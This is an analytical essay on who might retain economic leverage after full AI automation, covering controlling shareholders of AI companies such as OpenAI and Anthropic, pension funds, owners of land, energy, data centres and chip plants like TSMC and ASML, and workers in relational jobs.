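Trammell and Patel expect the concentration of wealth to reinforce itself after full automation. Rich people tend to save more of their income and have access to investments that others don't. While labour is scarce, heavy saving lowers returns and raises wages, which limits how far the rich can pull ahead. Without that limit, the biggest savers would own a growing share of the economy. Companies would also have less reason to sell stock to the public if the public had little money to invest.

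### Whether property rights would hold

Courts and police protect a retired investor's property just as they protect a factory manager's. So people can keep their property without being useful, at least from day to day. Many descendants of Europe's landed nobility are still rich, generations after farming stopped being the main source of wealth. If the law were equally stable after automation, idle owners might stay rich for a long time.

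The history of the nobility is less encouraging about whether owners keep their leverage. Before industrialisation, landowners held most of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. Over the next century or two they became a minor force in most industrial countries, in some without a revolution. The best returns came from factories and railways, which landowners often understood poorly, and the industrialists who did understand them kept much of the profit.

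Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects something similar to happen to human owners as a whole, with their share of capital falling to roughly zero. In a comment on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, he argues that AI would create new forms of capital, that investors couldn't just buy a slice of everything, and that AI systems would have better information than people about the new opportunities. Human owners could lose their share without any theft. If each round of investment left existing owners with 90% of their previous share of all capital, they would have less than half their original share after seven rounds.

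The comparison with the industrialists who overtook the nobility depends on whether AI systems can hold assets for themselves. The industrialists were people who could own what they earned. Trammell and Patel assume that after full automation the entrepreneurs will be capital, which people own and pass down to their children. The profits from new industries would then go to the AI systems' owners, and newcomers could no longer displace old fortunes by building those industries.

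The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most of the argument depends on this assumption. In *Dos Capital*, he agrees that inequality would grow without bound if AI replaced all labour, people kept the capital and control of their investments, and governments respected property without redistributing much. He calls this basic mathematics but sees no reason to expect those conditions to last. If AI systems could own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors. If they couldn't, he thinks they would struggle to make contracts or trade, which would make them less useful. He also warns that wealthy groups with little power have often lost their wealth to more powerful people.

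In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, and a state-owned rival later acquired the main production unit of his oil company, Yukos. Owning one of Russia's most important companies gave him little protection from a government that controlled the courts and the police.

Democracies have legal ways to take property too. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, discusses Senator Bernie Sanders's idea of a public fund and asks whether AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to one. Such a plan shows that the leverage owners have is partly granted by others. Zvi expects heavy redistribution if voters keep real control over capital. If they don't, he expects whoever has taken power to decide what happens to property. In both cases, owners would depend on others unless they held power themselves.

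Owners can invest elsewhere, a defence that doesn't require them to command any police. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor can't easily move a factory but can put all new investment in the other country. The second country would have twice as much capital as the first after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and after at most a year if it earns 100%. Automation would also let owners build in places with few workers.

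Owners could gain considerable leverage over any single government by threatening to invest elsewhere. The threat is less useful against a government willing to seize what has already been built, or against several governments acting together. It also requires at least one country where the owners' property is safe.

### Whether shares bring control

Many people who own shares in an AI company have no real say in it, because the founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined. At Meta, one class of shares carries ten votes per share. In 2025 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held nearly all of that class, which gave him about 61% of the votes with less than 14% of the company's shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together had just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through a similar arrangement.

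Ownership and control are even more separate at OpenAI. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held about 26%. Employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the company's board and can remove its members, so it has formal control despite holding a slightly smaller stake than Microsoft. People with Microsoft shares in a savings account indirectly own a tiny part of OpenAI but have no vote there.

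Anthropic gave the power to elect a majority of its board over time to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no vote or board seat. In both companies, large investors accepted a financial stake with limited formal power, though such terms can change when a company raises money or lists its shares.

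Investors can also have informal power over an AI company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which didn't answer to shareholders, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but could not vote on the decision. It offered to hire Altman and the staff, most of whom threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Microsoft's money and computing power gave it leverage, but the offer worked because OpenAI needed its employees. If AI systems did the employees' work, a board in the same position could ignore such a threat, and the legal right to appoint the board would matter more.

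Automation might also concentrate decisions within the investing class. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that investors may get the best returns by pooling their capital and letting a few people or AI agents decide what to do with it. At present, neither large nor small funds consistently do better. If AI let everyone analyse the same information, access to capital might become the main advantage, which would favour the largest pools. Each investor would then have a financial reason to give up control.

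A controlling owner, such as a founder with 61% of the votes, can appoint directors and dismiss managers, but this power is of little use if the owner doesn't know what the managers are doing. Shareholders already know far less about a company than the people who run it. If AI systems ran the company in ways too fast and complex for any person to follow, the owner might approve decisions without understanding the alternatives. The owner's remaining control would depend on whether the AI systems reliably did what the owner wanted. If they did, one person could direct a huge organisation without the cooperation of any employees, which no owner can do today.

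### How many owners have leverage, and for how long

Counting shareholders greatly overstates the size of this group. Tens of millions of Americans own shares, but hardly any could change what an AI company does. Those who could are founders with special voting shares, the trustees and directors who appoint boards, and the heads of a few very large investors. They probably number in the hundreds at most across the leading companies, and some, like Anthropic's trustees, own no shares. The richest 0.1% of households might have some collective leverage through where they invest, but they could use it only by acting in similar ways.

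Controlling owners could keep their leverage well after most other people had lost theirs. A government that relied on a company's AI for its revenue, administration and defence would harm itself by acting against the company's controlling owners. It would also have a strong reason to build its own systems or take over the company's. Who prevailed in a dispute might depend on whose orders the AI systems followed, and owning shares wouldn't guarantee control of them. Ordinary shareholders are in a weaker position because they rely on courts and on rules that others could change, though their numbers may help them while elections still decide who governs.

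Controlling owners have little financial reason to use their leverage for the displaced majority. Most of the money for redistribution would have to come from them, and they wouldn't need the majority's labour. Their companies would lose customers if most people had no income, but owners would get back only part of the taxes they paid to keep those customers buying. Zvi guesses that most small groups in control of a very rich economy would share some of the wealth while keeping the power. That could leave people materially comfortable but unable to insist that the payments continue.

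The OpenAI Foundation is a partial exception, because its charitable purpose is to make sure that AI benefits all of humanity. But the displaced majority can't vote for its directors, and would depend on how the directors interpreted that purpose.

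## Pension funds and small savers

Many people own a tiny part of an AI company through their pension. AustralianSuper, Australia's largest pension fund, invests the savings of more than 3.6 million people, and its filings show stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Peach, 2026, *Australian pension giant AustralianSuper nabs OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI stakes*, Australian Financial Review). If savers like these could influence the companies they partly own, they would be one of the largest groups to keep leverage. Whether they can depends on how much of the industry their funds own, who casts the shareholder votes, and whether the funds could survive without contributions from wages.

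### How much AI the funds hold

The best figures are for American public pensions, which cover teachers, police officers and other state and local employees. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) examined the regulatory filings of the 25 largest funds. The 23 that disclosed holdings had at least 8.6% of their assets in about 50 listed companies related to AI. If all public pension funds hold 8% to 10%, the total is $513 billion to $642 billion.

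This is certainly an undercount. Many funds hire outside managers, whose filings don't show which client owns which shares. None of the 25 reported its private investments in particular AI companies. The filings also date from early 2026, before Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed their shares. In *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*, Randazzo describes how staff at Los Angeles County's $94 billion fund sorted its listed and private holdings into categories and found that between 8% and 19% of the fund was in AI. That share had grown because AI companies had come to make up so much of the market, not because staff had set out to bet on AI.

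Estimates for index funds are much higher. An index fund buys every company on a published list, usually in proportion to its market value. Benham and MacLellan, in *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question*, put companies linked to AI at about 48% of a leading index of American shares and 37% of a worldwide one in April 2026. They include power generators and makers of grid equipment whose revenue depends on the AI buildout. Their figures cover only shares, but pension funds also own bonds and property. American public funds have about 44% of their money in shares, according to InvestmentNews' *Public pensions still $1.13T short despite best funded status since 2009* (2026). A fund whose shares matched these indexes would therefore have 16% to 21% of its total assets in companies linked to AI. That is near the top of the Los Angeles range, so the estimates conflict less than they seem to.

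Some funds bought into AI companies before the public could. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic, according to AsianInvestor's *News Hub*. The Danish fund PKA also invested early. B.T.'s *Anthropics børsnotering giver pensionskasse milliardgevinst* (2026) reported that PKA expected to gain 1.5 to 2 billion kroner (a few hundred million dollars) when Anthropic went public. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, 19 November 2026.

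This is a lot of money for Danish pensioners, but it is a very small part of Anthropic, which investors expected to be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Even the higher estimate for all American public pensions, $642 billion across 50 companies, is less than half of Anthropic's expected value.

Who receives the gains also matters. Most American public plans promise a pension based on salary and years of service, so a good investment mainly makes the promise safer and reduces what taxpayers must contribute later. State employees may therefore benefit less directly than WWAY's *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees* (2026) suggests. At AustralianSuper, by contrast, most members have accounts that rise and fall with the fund's returns, so they own the gains more directly.

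### From the saver to the company vote

An employer sends part of a worker's pay to a fund, often because the law requires it, as in Australia. Trustees decide how to invest the money and often hire an asset manager to do it. The trustees or the manager then vote on the worker's behalf at the annual meetings of companies in which the fund holds shares. This is called proxy voting.

Savers have some choice over where their money goes. Most Australians can change funds, and Americans with a 401(k), a common type of workplace retirement account, can choose from the investments their employer offers. But neither choice gives them a vote at any company.

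Savers have more influence over trustees, though how much varies widely by fund. AustralianSuper's members can question its directors at an annual meeting but don't elect them. Members of CalPERS, a California fund and the largest public pension fund in the United States, elect six of its thirteen board members. The North Carolina Investment Authority (2026), which manages the state's pension money, has a board chaired by the elected state treasurer. An elected treasurer answers to all voters, most of whom aren't members of the fund, so part of savers' influence over trustees comes from voting in ordinary elections.

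Asset managers are harder for savers to influence. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds should give people with 401(k) accounts a stake in Anthropic over time, but the company that runs the fund will normally vote those shares. BlackRock and Vanguard have begun to let some investors pick from a short list of voting policies, which gives them a say in the general approach to voting rather than in particular decisions.

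Even if everyone earlier in the chain agrees, savers' votes may not count for much at the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how Anthropic divided voting power for its listing. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. All the ordinary shares together carry 49.9%, however many exist. The Long-Term Benefit Trust keeps its power to elect most of the board. Anthropic warns in its filing that ordinary shareholders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". They would decide only if a majority of the co-founders couldn't agree, because the founders' share would then follow the split of the ordinary votes.

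In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### Whether trustees can act for workers

Trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to manage the money for the people it belongs to. American federal law requires trustees of private-sector pension plans to act solely in members' interest and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that "benefits" means financial benefits. State laws set similar duties for public funds. A fund for office clerks may therefore buy shares in a company whose software replaces clerks, and its trustees could face legal trouble for turning down a good investment to protect members' jobs.

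Armstrong's *British pensions are about to bankroll the American tech revolution* applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that a retiree in Leeds shouldn't receive less because the best investments are in California, even if British money then pays for American data centres and jobs. Pay, like the law, can encourage fund managers to put returns first. North Carolina's investment staff earn bonuses only if the fund significantly exceeds its assumed 6.5% return. Refusing to buy founder-controlled companies could also reduce returns, since technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market.

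The law professor David Webber argues for shareholder activism by workers' funds in *The Rise of the Working-Class Shareholder* (2018). He says trustees should consider members' jobs because members have an economic interest in keeping them, and because their wages pay for the contributions. For most people of working age, keeping their job matters more financially than a higher return on their pension. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and has $100,000 in the fund gains $1,000 a year from an extra percentage point of return, but loses fifty times as much if the job disappears.

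However, one fund's refusal to invest rarely saves its members' jobs. Another investor buys the shares, the company automates anyway, and the members lose both their wages and the profit. Retired members have no job to protect. Webber's argument therefore works best where a fund, alone or with others, can change what a company does, which requires the company to need something from the fund.

One campaign that met this condition followed the closure of the American toy retailer Toys "R" Us in 2018. More than 30,000 people lost their jobs, and former employees demanded severance pay from the private equity firms that had owned the chain, including KKR and Bain Capital. These firms raise much of their money from public pension funds, so the workers took their case to the funds' boards. Minnesota's board delayed new investments with KKR while it investigated. That November, KKR and Bain set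 up a $20 million fund for the workers, which came to roughly $600 each and was well below the $75 million the workers said they were owed. The company no longer needed their labour, but they got something from its owners because the owners would soon be asking pension funds for money again.

A much larger group of funds failed to win changes at SpaceX. In May 2026 the heads of New York's state and city pension systems and of CalPERS, who together managed over $1 trillion, wrote to the company about its plans to go public. *Letter to SpaceX* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) noted that Elon Musk would have about 79% of the votes with about 42% of the shares, and that nobody could dismiss him as chief executive without his consent. The pension heads asked for one vote per share, or at least for the extra votes to expire within seven years. They also asked SpaceX to have a majority of independent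 directors and to drop its plan to make shareholders take complaints to private arbitration instead of court.

SpaceX kept the arbitration rule, as Fortune (2026) reported later that month. It also listed with two classes of shares, and Musk's extra votes have no expiry date, according to the National Law Review. The listing raised a record $75 billion.

The letter contains the likely reason. In it, the pension leaders call SpaceX an "unavoidable holding", because their funds invest much of their money in indexes that would almost certainly include the company. They meant this as an argument for better governance, but they were also telling SpaceX that their funds would buy the shares whatever it decided. Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) reports that several index firms had agreed to add the company faster than usual, which brought the purchases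 forward. A fund committed to buying everything in an index can still complain and vote, but it can no longer threaten not to invest.

Pension funds probably have the most leverage when an AI company is raising private money and they can still refuse to invest. That opportunity may not last, since a company that earns enough from AI can pay for its own expansion. The funds would also have to ask for something other than a higher return, and their duty to members discourages this.

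### What happens when contributions stop

A pension fund gets money from investment returns and from contributions, which are taken from wages or tied to them. Near-universal automation would remove most of the contributions, but the fund would still have to pay pensions.

An imaginary fund with assets of 100 pays out 6 a year and receives 4 in contributions, so it needs a return of 2% to keep its assets steady. If contributions stop, it needs 6%. In the table, the fund earns its return on the assets it holds at the start of each year and pays pensions at the end.

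| Return and contributions | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, contributions continue | 103 | 138 | 199 |
| 5%, contributions stop | 99 | 87 | 67 |
| 20%, contributions stop | 114 | 463 | 2,714 |

At 5%, the fund without contributions loses only 1 in its first year, but its shrinking balance earns less each year and the money runs out in year 37. At 20%, the fund earns more than three times what it pays out, so losing the contributions makes little difference. A fund can keep paying indefinitely without contributions if its rate of return is at least its yearly payout divided by its assets.

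American public funds have earned an average of 8.69% a year over the past decade, which would be enough in this example, but contributions were at a record high. Public employers now pay 31.83 cents for every dollar of payroll, according to the Equable Institute. Only 9.42 cents goes to new benefits, and the rest pays down a shortfall from earlier years. That shortfall doesn't shrink when a government employs fewer people. If its payroll halved, the same repayment would take about 45 cents of each remaining dollar instead of 22. Randazzo warns of this problem on a smaller scale, as governments that use AI hire fewer workers. With no payroll at all, the money would have to come from taxes, and the government would have lost its revenue from taxing wages.

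A fund without contributions may also have to sell assets at a bad time. In *Investment portfolio and asset class capabilities*, AustralianSuper links its large holdings of unlisted assets to its "substantial and recurring cash inflows". Unlisted assets, which include stakes in AI companies that haven't gone public, are slow to sell. A fund that had to sell assets to pay pensions could hold fewer of them, so it might miss the early growth that made PKA's investment so profitable.

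Holding AI shares gives a pension fund some protection, because the technology that ends its members' contributions might also produce very high returns. If the AI boom collapses instead, the fund loses money but its members probably keep their jobs. Savers lose out if automation succeeds but the profits go elsewhere, for instance to customers through low prices or to private companies the fund couldn't invest in. Funds also own many businesses that AI could ruin. Randazzo's examples include logistics, legal services and media.

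Even a pension fund that earned 20% would stop gaining members once employers stopped hiring. Someone who was 25 at that point would have a few years of savings, and their children would have none of their own. Savers would become an older and smaller group as members died, unless they could leave their accounts to their families or governments opened accounts for people who had never worked.

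## Owners of land, energy, data centres and chip plants

The owner of the only factory that makes an essential part can threaten to withhold it. A pension fund that has to buy every company in an index doesn't have that kind of leverage, because it can't withhold its money. Automation might strengthen owners of essential inputs, since machines that do all the work still need electricity, chips and land.

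A chokepoint is a scarce input that production needs and cannot quickly replace. People often make two claims about the owners of chokepoints, and either can be true without the other. The first is that they will earn a large share of income as everything else becomes cheap. The second is that they can stop production, which would give them leverage.

### What a chokepoint is worth

In 2024 the United States imported about $170 million of rare earth compounds and metals, a trivial amount for an economy of its size. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of these metals, and Ford soon had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets. Within months the American government agreed to lift restrictions on chip-design software sales to China in return for new supplies.

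An example in *Capital in the 22nd Century* helps explain the gap between income and leverage. In a desert where a few people own all the water, any one of them gains by digging another well. If they all dig, the price of water falls so far that their combined income drops. But everyone else would still die without water. The owners' income depends on what buyers would pay for a little more water, while their leverage depends on what buyers would lose if they had none.

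Suppose an input sells for $1 billion a year, supports $100 billion of output a year, and would take two years to replace. If the owner stops selling it, buyers lose about $200 billion of output before the replacement is ready, a hundred times the $2 billion in sales that the owner gives up.

The threat is worth no more than the buyers' cheapest way around it, so $200 billion is an upper limit.

| Buyers' position | Largest loss the owner can threaten |
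|---|---|
| No preparation | $200 billion |
| Six months' supply in storage | $150 billion |
| Replacement half built, with a year to go | $100 billion |
| Seizing the input would cost $30 billion in total | $30 billion |
| Replacement ready | none |

The cost of seizure includes output lost while new managers learn the job, and any retaliation by the owner's allies.

A threat also gives buyers a reason to prepare. If a backup costs $20 billion and would prevent the whole $200 billion loss, it is worth building once the chance of a cutoff exceeds 10%. So an owner who never uses a chokepoint may keep it longer than one who does. Russia supplied more than 40% of the European Union's imports of pipeline gas in 2021. It cut deliveries in 2022 and prices soared, but by 2023 its share was about 8%, because Europeans had bought gas elsewhere and used less.

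### Land and natural resources

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate that owners of natural resources (fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture) earn less than 5% of world income. They find no overall trend in this share over the past half century, although the world's population doubled. If resources had become a tighter constraint on production, their owners' share should have grown.

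Eden and Kuruc conclude that the share is unlikely to grow substantially. But their argument assumes that future human populations will be fairly close in size to past ones. Robots that build more robots would not be limited in this way, and their demand for metal and space could grow a thousandfold, far beyond anything in the data. Trammell and Patel accept the 5% figure and think it may stay low for a long time. They presume it would eventually rise to 100% if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, because machines would be plentiful and only materials and space would be scarce.

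The 5% figure excludes urban land, which would raise it considerably. City land is valuable mainly because it is near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect that nearness to matter less after automation, though land under business parks might gain value. They note that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A rancher may therefore own more of what an automated economy needs than a suburban family with the same wealth.

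Even if the share rises, most landowners will find it hard to stop production. A company can usually build on another plot, and if it needs a particular one, the government can often force a sale. In 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed the city of New London, Connecticut, to take people's homes for a private redevelopment project. The decision was so unpopular that most states then restricted the practice, so homeowners owe much of their protection to voters.

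Landowners are also easier to tax than investors who can build abroad, because land can't be moved and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. This makes land a good source of revenue for a displaced majority that still controls the government. But the revenue can't exceed what the land earns, so as long as resources bring in 5% of income, taxing them could pay for only modest redistribution.

Poor countries with valuable minerals have a similar problem. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would receive only about 5% of global income. In practice, foreigners own many of these countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

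### Electricity

Electricity is closer to being a chokepoint than land, because a data centre stops almost immediately without it. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by the end of the decade, double the current amount, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. An earlier IEA report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projected 950 terawatt-hours, which would be only about 3% of global demand.

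Some places are short of electricity for AI, though the world as a whole is not. According to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), the November outlook found that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about the same as Britain's peak demand.

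Builders of data centres often have to wait years for a grid connection. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting, including solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks that better use of existing grids and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term. If so, much of the shortage comes from how regulators and grid companies manage the queue. This gives them leverage over AI companies for now, but it depends on authority that others have granted them.

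American developers are trying to avoid the queue for grid connections by building gas power stations next to their data centres. The IEA tracked these projects with satellite images and found that about a fifth had begun construction or land clearing. Such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because it must be reliable without help from the grid. It also needs gas turbines, orders for which rose by 70% in 2025. Developers who avoid the grid queue may therefore have to wait for the few firms that make turbines. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes similar shortages of transformers.

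Share prices suggest investors expect equipment makers to gain more than energy companies in general. The IEA found that demand from AI is too small to raise the value of the energy sector as a whole, while the shares of turbine makers, electrical equipment makers and some nuclear companies now move more closely with AI. These firms could earn a lot for a few years, but high profits encourage them and their rivals to build more factories.

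Owners of any particular fuel are in a weaker position, because regions use different fuels. Kitson reports that by 2030 gas should supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables around 70% in the European Union.

When the war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz, gas prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest since the crisis of 2022–23, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The agency still expected global electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026. Boshell (2026), in *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?*, describes a longer-term response of faster clean electrification in some countries and more reliance on fossil fuels in others. A country that replaces imported gas with solar panels probably weakens gas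 exporters permanently, because the panels don't need fuel deliveries, whereas a country that switches to another fuel may switch back.

AI companies can also reduce the energy each task needs, which the IEA says has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. So far they have used the savings to do more. Generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

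### Data centres and the people who live near them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its data don't cover every owner. Epoch AI found that Google had the most, largely because it designs many of its own chips.

These owners have some leverage over AI developers that rent from them. In May 2026 the world's AI computing power was equivalent to around 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the leading developers used less than half of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to own more of their computing power. Owning more would make them harder to cut off. While the five companies compete, a developer that quarrels with one of them can try to rent from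 another. If the five acted together, they could stop much of the industry, but the governments of the countries where they did so can regulate them or break them up.

It's less clear how much these owners will earn. In an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel pointed out that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Trammell attributes this to people repeatedly running out of valuable uses for extra computation. AI may have changed this. Renting an H100 cost more at the time of the interview than three years earlier, even though much better chips had become available, because better AI models can do more valuable work on the same chip. If new uses keep appearing, owners of data centres could receive a growing share of income. If they stop appearing, computing power could become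 plentiful and cheap.

Local residents can also have leverage over a data centre without owning it, because the developer usually needs planning permission. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed by opponents between May 2024 and March 2025, most of it delayed. It counted another $98 billion in the next three months. This leverage doesn't depend on anyone's job, and ordinary people in thousands of places have it.

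Any one town has limited leverage because the developer can go elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large planned data centre. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer redesigned the data centre to use much less water and continued with the project in the surrounding county.

Suppose a data centre would earn $2 billion a year and moving it would cause a six-month delay. A town's refusal would then cost the developer about $1 billion, so the town could reasonably ask for lower electricity bills or a new school, but it couldn't stop AI or demand a permanent income for everyone. To do that, most towns with suitable sites would have to refuse at once, probably through a state or national law. The anger over data centres in the 2026 midterms suggests this is possible, but state governments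 can also overrule towns that refuse. Trammell and Patel raise the possibility that companies will eventually put large amounts of equipment in international waters or in space, where no neighbour could object.

### Chip plants

Some of the hardest inputs to replace are in chip production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's main AI chips. It relies on machines that print tiny patterns using extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The IEA expects the current shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

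TSMC's revenue was about $90 billion in 2024, less than a thousandth of world output. That year Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its output, with the loss of chips among the main causes. The estimate covers much more than the loss of TSMC, but it suggests that the company is far more important to the world economy than its revenue indicates.

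Stopping the supply of chips hurts buyers more slowly than cutting off their electricity, because existing data centres can keep running. If 10% of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 81% would still be working after two years. At first, buyers would mainly lose their planned growth. This would give them time to find alternatives, though losing a year of growth might still be serious for a country in a military race.

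Building alternatives has been slow. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020, and large-scale production there began only in late 2024, even though the company already knew how to make the chips. China has gone further than many people expected with older equipment. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip made in China without ASML's best machines, which the Dutch government had never let ASML sell there.

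Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about two decades to turn its first prototypes into a commercial product. ASML is probably the strongest chokepoint described here, but its shareholders can't freely use that leverage because governments decide which countries may buy its machines.

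AI could make all these alternatives faster to build. If automated engineers could copy in three months what used to take two years, the $200 billion threat in the earlier example would shrink to $25 billion. But an automated economy might also be much larger. If the input supported ten times as much output, the threat would rise to $250 billion. Whether owners of chokepoints gain or lose leverage therefore depends partly on whether AI increases output more than it speeds up the building of substitutes.

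### When the owner is a state

Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there, and that local workers have little to do with the decision. The Gulf governments could shut these data centres down, which gives them some leverage over the companies. But the governments can't get the best American chips without export licences from Washington. The Gulf states are also exposed to attack. The IEA reports that data centres in conflict zones have become targets, and the trouble in the Strait of Hormuz showed that a Gulf state can own a vast amount of gas and still be unable to deliver it.

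Most people in the Emirates don't share this leverage. Only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and citizens don't elect the rulers who control the oil and the data centres. Citizens receive public jobs and subsidies, which the rulers have so far had reasons to provide.

Taiwan's 23 million people are in a better position. They elect their government, which restricts how soon TSMC may use its newest technology abroad, so they have some control over the chokepoint even though foreigners own most of the company's shares. The main benefit to them is security. Other countries would lose so much if the factories stopped that they have a strong reason to help defend the island, which is often called the "silicon shield". Each advanced factory that TSMC opens in Arizona weakens this reason a little. Taiwanese voters may therefore want to keep production at home when TSMC's customers want it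 spread across more countries.

Taiwan's leverage also depends on inputs that other countries control. It imports nearly all its energy, and in 2025 it stored only enough liquefied natural gas for about 11 days. A naval blockade could shut down its chip plants without attacking them.

### Seizure and force

Governments can respond to a chokepoint by taking it over. How well this works depends on whether the seized assets are useful without the previous owner's help.

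In 1951 Iran nationalised the British-owned company that produced its oil. British technicians left, Britain organised a boycott, and production fell from more than 240 million barrels in 1950 to about 11 million in 1952. Customers bought from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq instead. In 1953 Britain and the United States backed a coup that removed Iran's prime minister. Saudi Arabia avoided most of these problems when it bought out the American owners of its oil company, Aramco, in stages during the 1970s and kept the foreign experts working.

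A more recent case involved Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes cheap, simple chips for cars. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the head office, but the company still relied on plants in China for most of its final assembly and testing. China responded by blocking exports from those plants. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

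These cases suggest that owners are fairly safe from any one government if their assets are spread across several countries, but not if they have a single plant at home. However, the plants in these cases needed many skilled people, and a government would probably lose less by seizing an automated one. If AI systems ran a chip plant and the government gained control of them, the plant might work normally the next day, because it would not depend on technicians who could leave, as the British technicians did in Iran. The owner would then need some other way to deter seizure, such as software that stopped working without approval from abroad.

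Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. That ability might discourage an invasion aimed at capturing the chip plants, but not one aimed at denying chips to everyone else, because destroying a plant is much easier than running it.

### The people who run the plants

For now, owners of chip plants depend on their employees. In 2023 TSMC delayed the opening of its Arizona factory because it couldn't find enough people with the skills to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Much of what these technicians know comes from years of solving problems on particular machines, so a rival can't simply look it up.

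Employees can sometimes use this to get higher pay. In September 2025 SK Hynix, which was making large profits from memory chips for AI, agreed with its unions to pay out 10% of its yearly operating profit as bonuses. A strike at Samsung in July 2024 was less successful. Thousands of workers joined, but Samsung said production continued normally, partly because machines already do most of the routine work in a memory plant. This suggests that chip workers have more leverage when they can leave for a competitor than when they stop work for a few days. Dockworkers have used their ability to shut down ports to win contracts that limit automation, but a chip company that accepted such limits could fall behind its rivals.

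The construction boom should protect skilled engineers and electricians for some years, because building and repairing plants involves more unusual problems than running them. That protection would end under near-universal automation. At most, these workers can obtain something they would keep after machines replace them, such as shares. The SK Hynix agreement is supposed to last ten years, but the bonuses go to employees, so a worker replaced by a machine would stop receiving them.

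## Work that people want done by a human

Workers whose customers insist on a human might keep their jobs after machines can do nearly everything else, and they far outnumber the owners of AI companies or chip plants. A priest who conducts funerals is one example, since a machine can already recite the service but most mourners want a person. An electrician who repairs a chip plant, by contrast, has a job because no robot can do it yet.

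The relational sector consists of goods and services that buyers value partly because a human provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that this sector will still employ many people in rich countries after automation. He includes in it nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and hospitality staff, as well as artists and craftspeople.

The relational part of a job's value is the extra that customers would pay for a person to do it if a machine could produce exactly the same result. A plumber's customers would mostly pay nothing extra, because they just want the leak fixed, so plumbers would keep their jobs only until robots could do the work.

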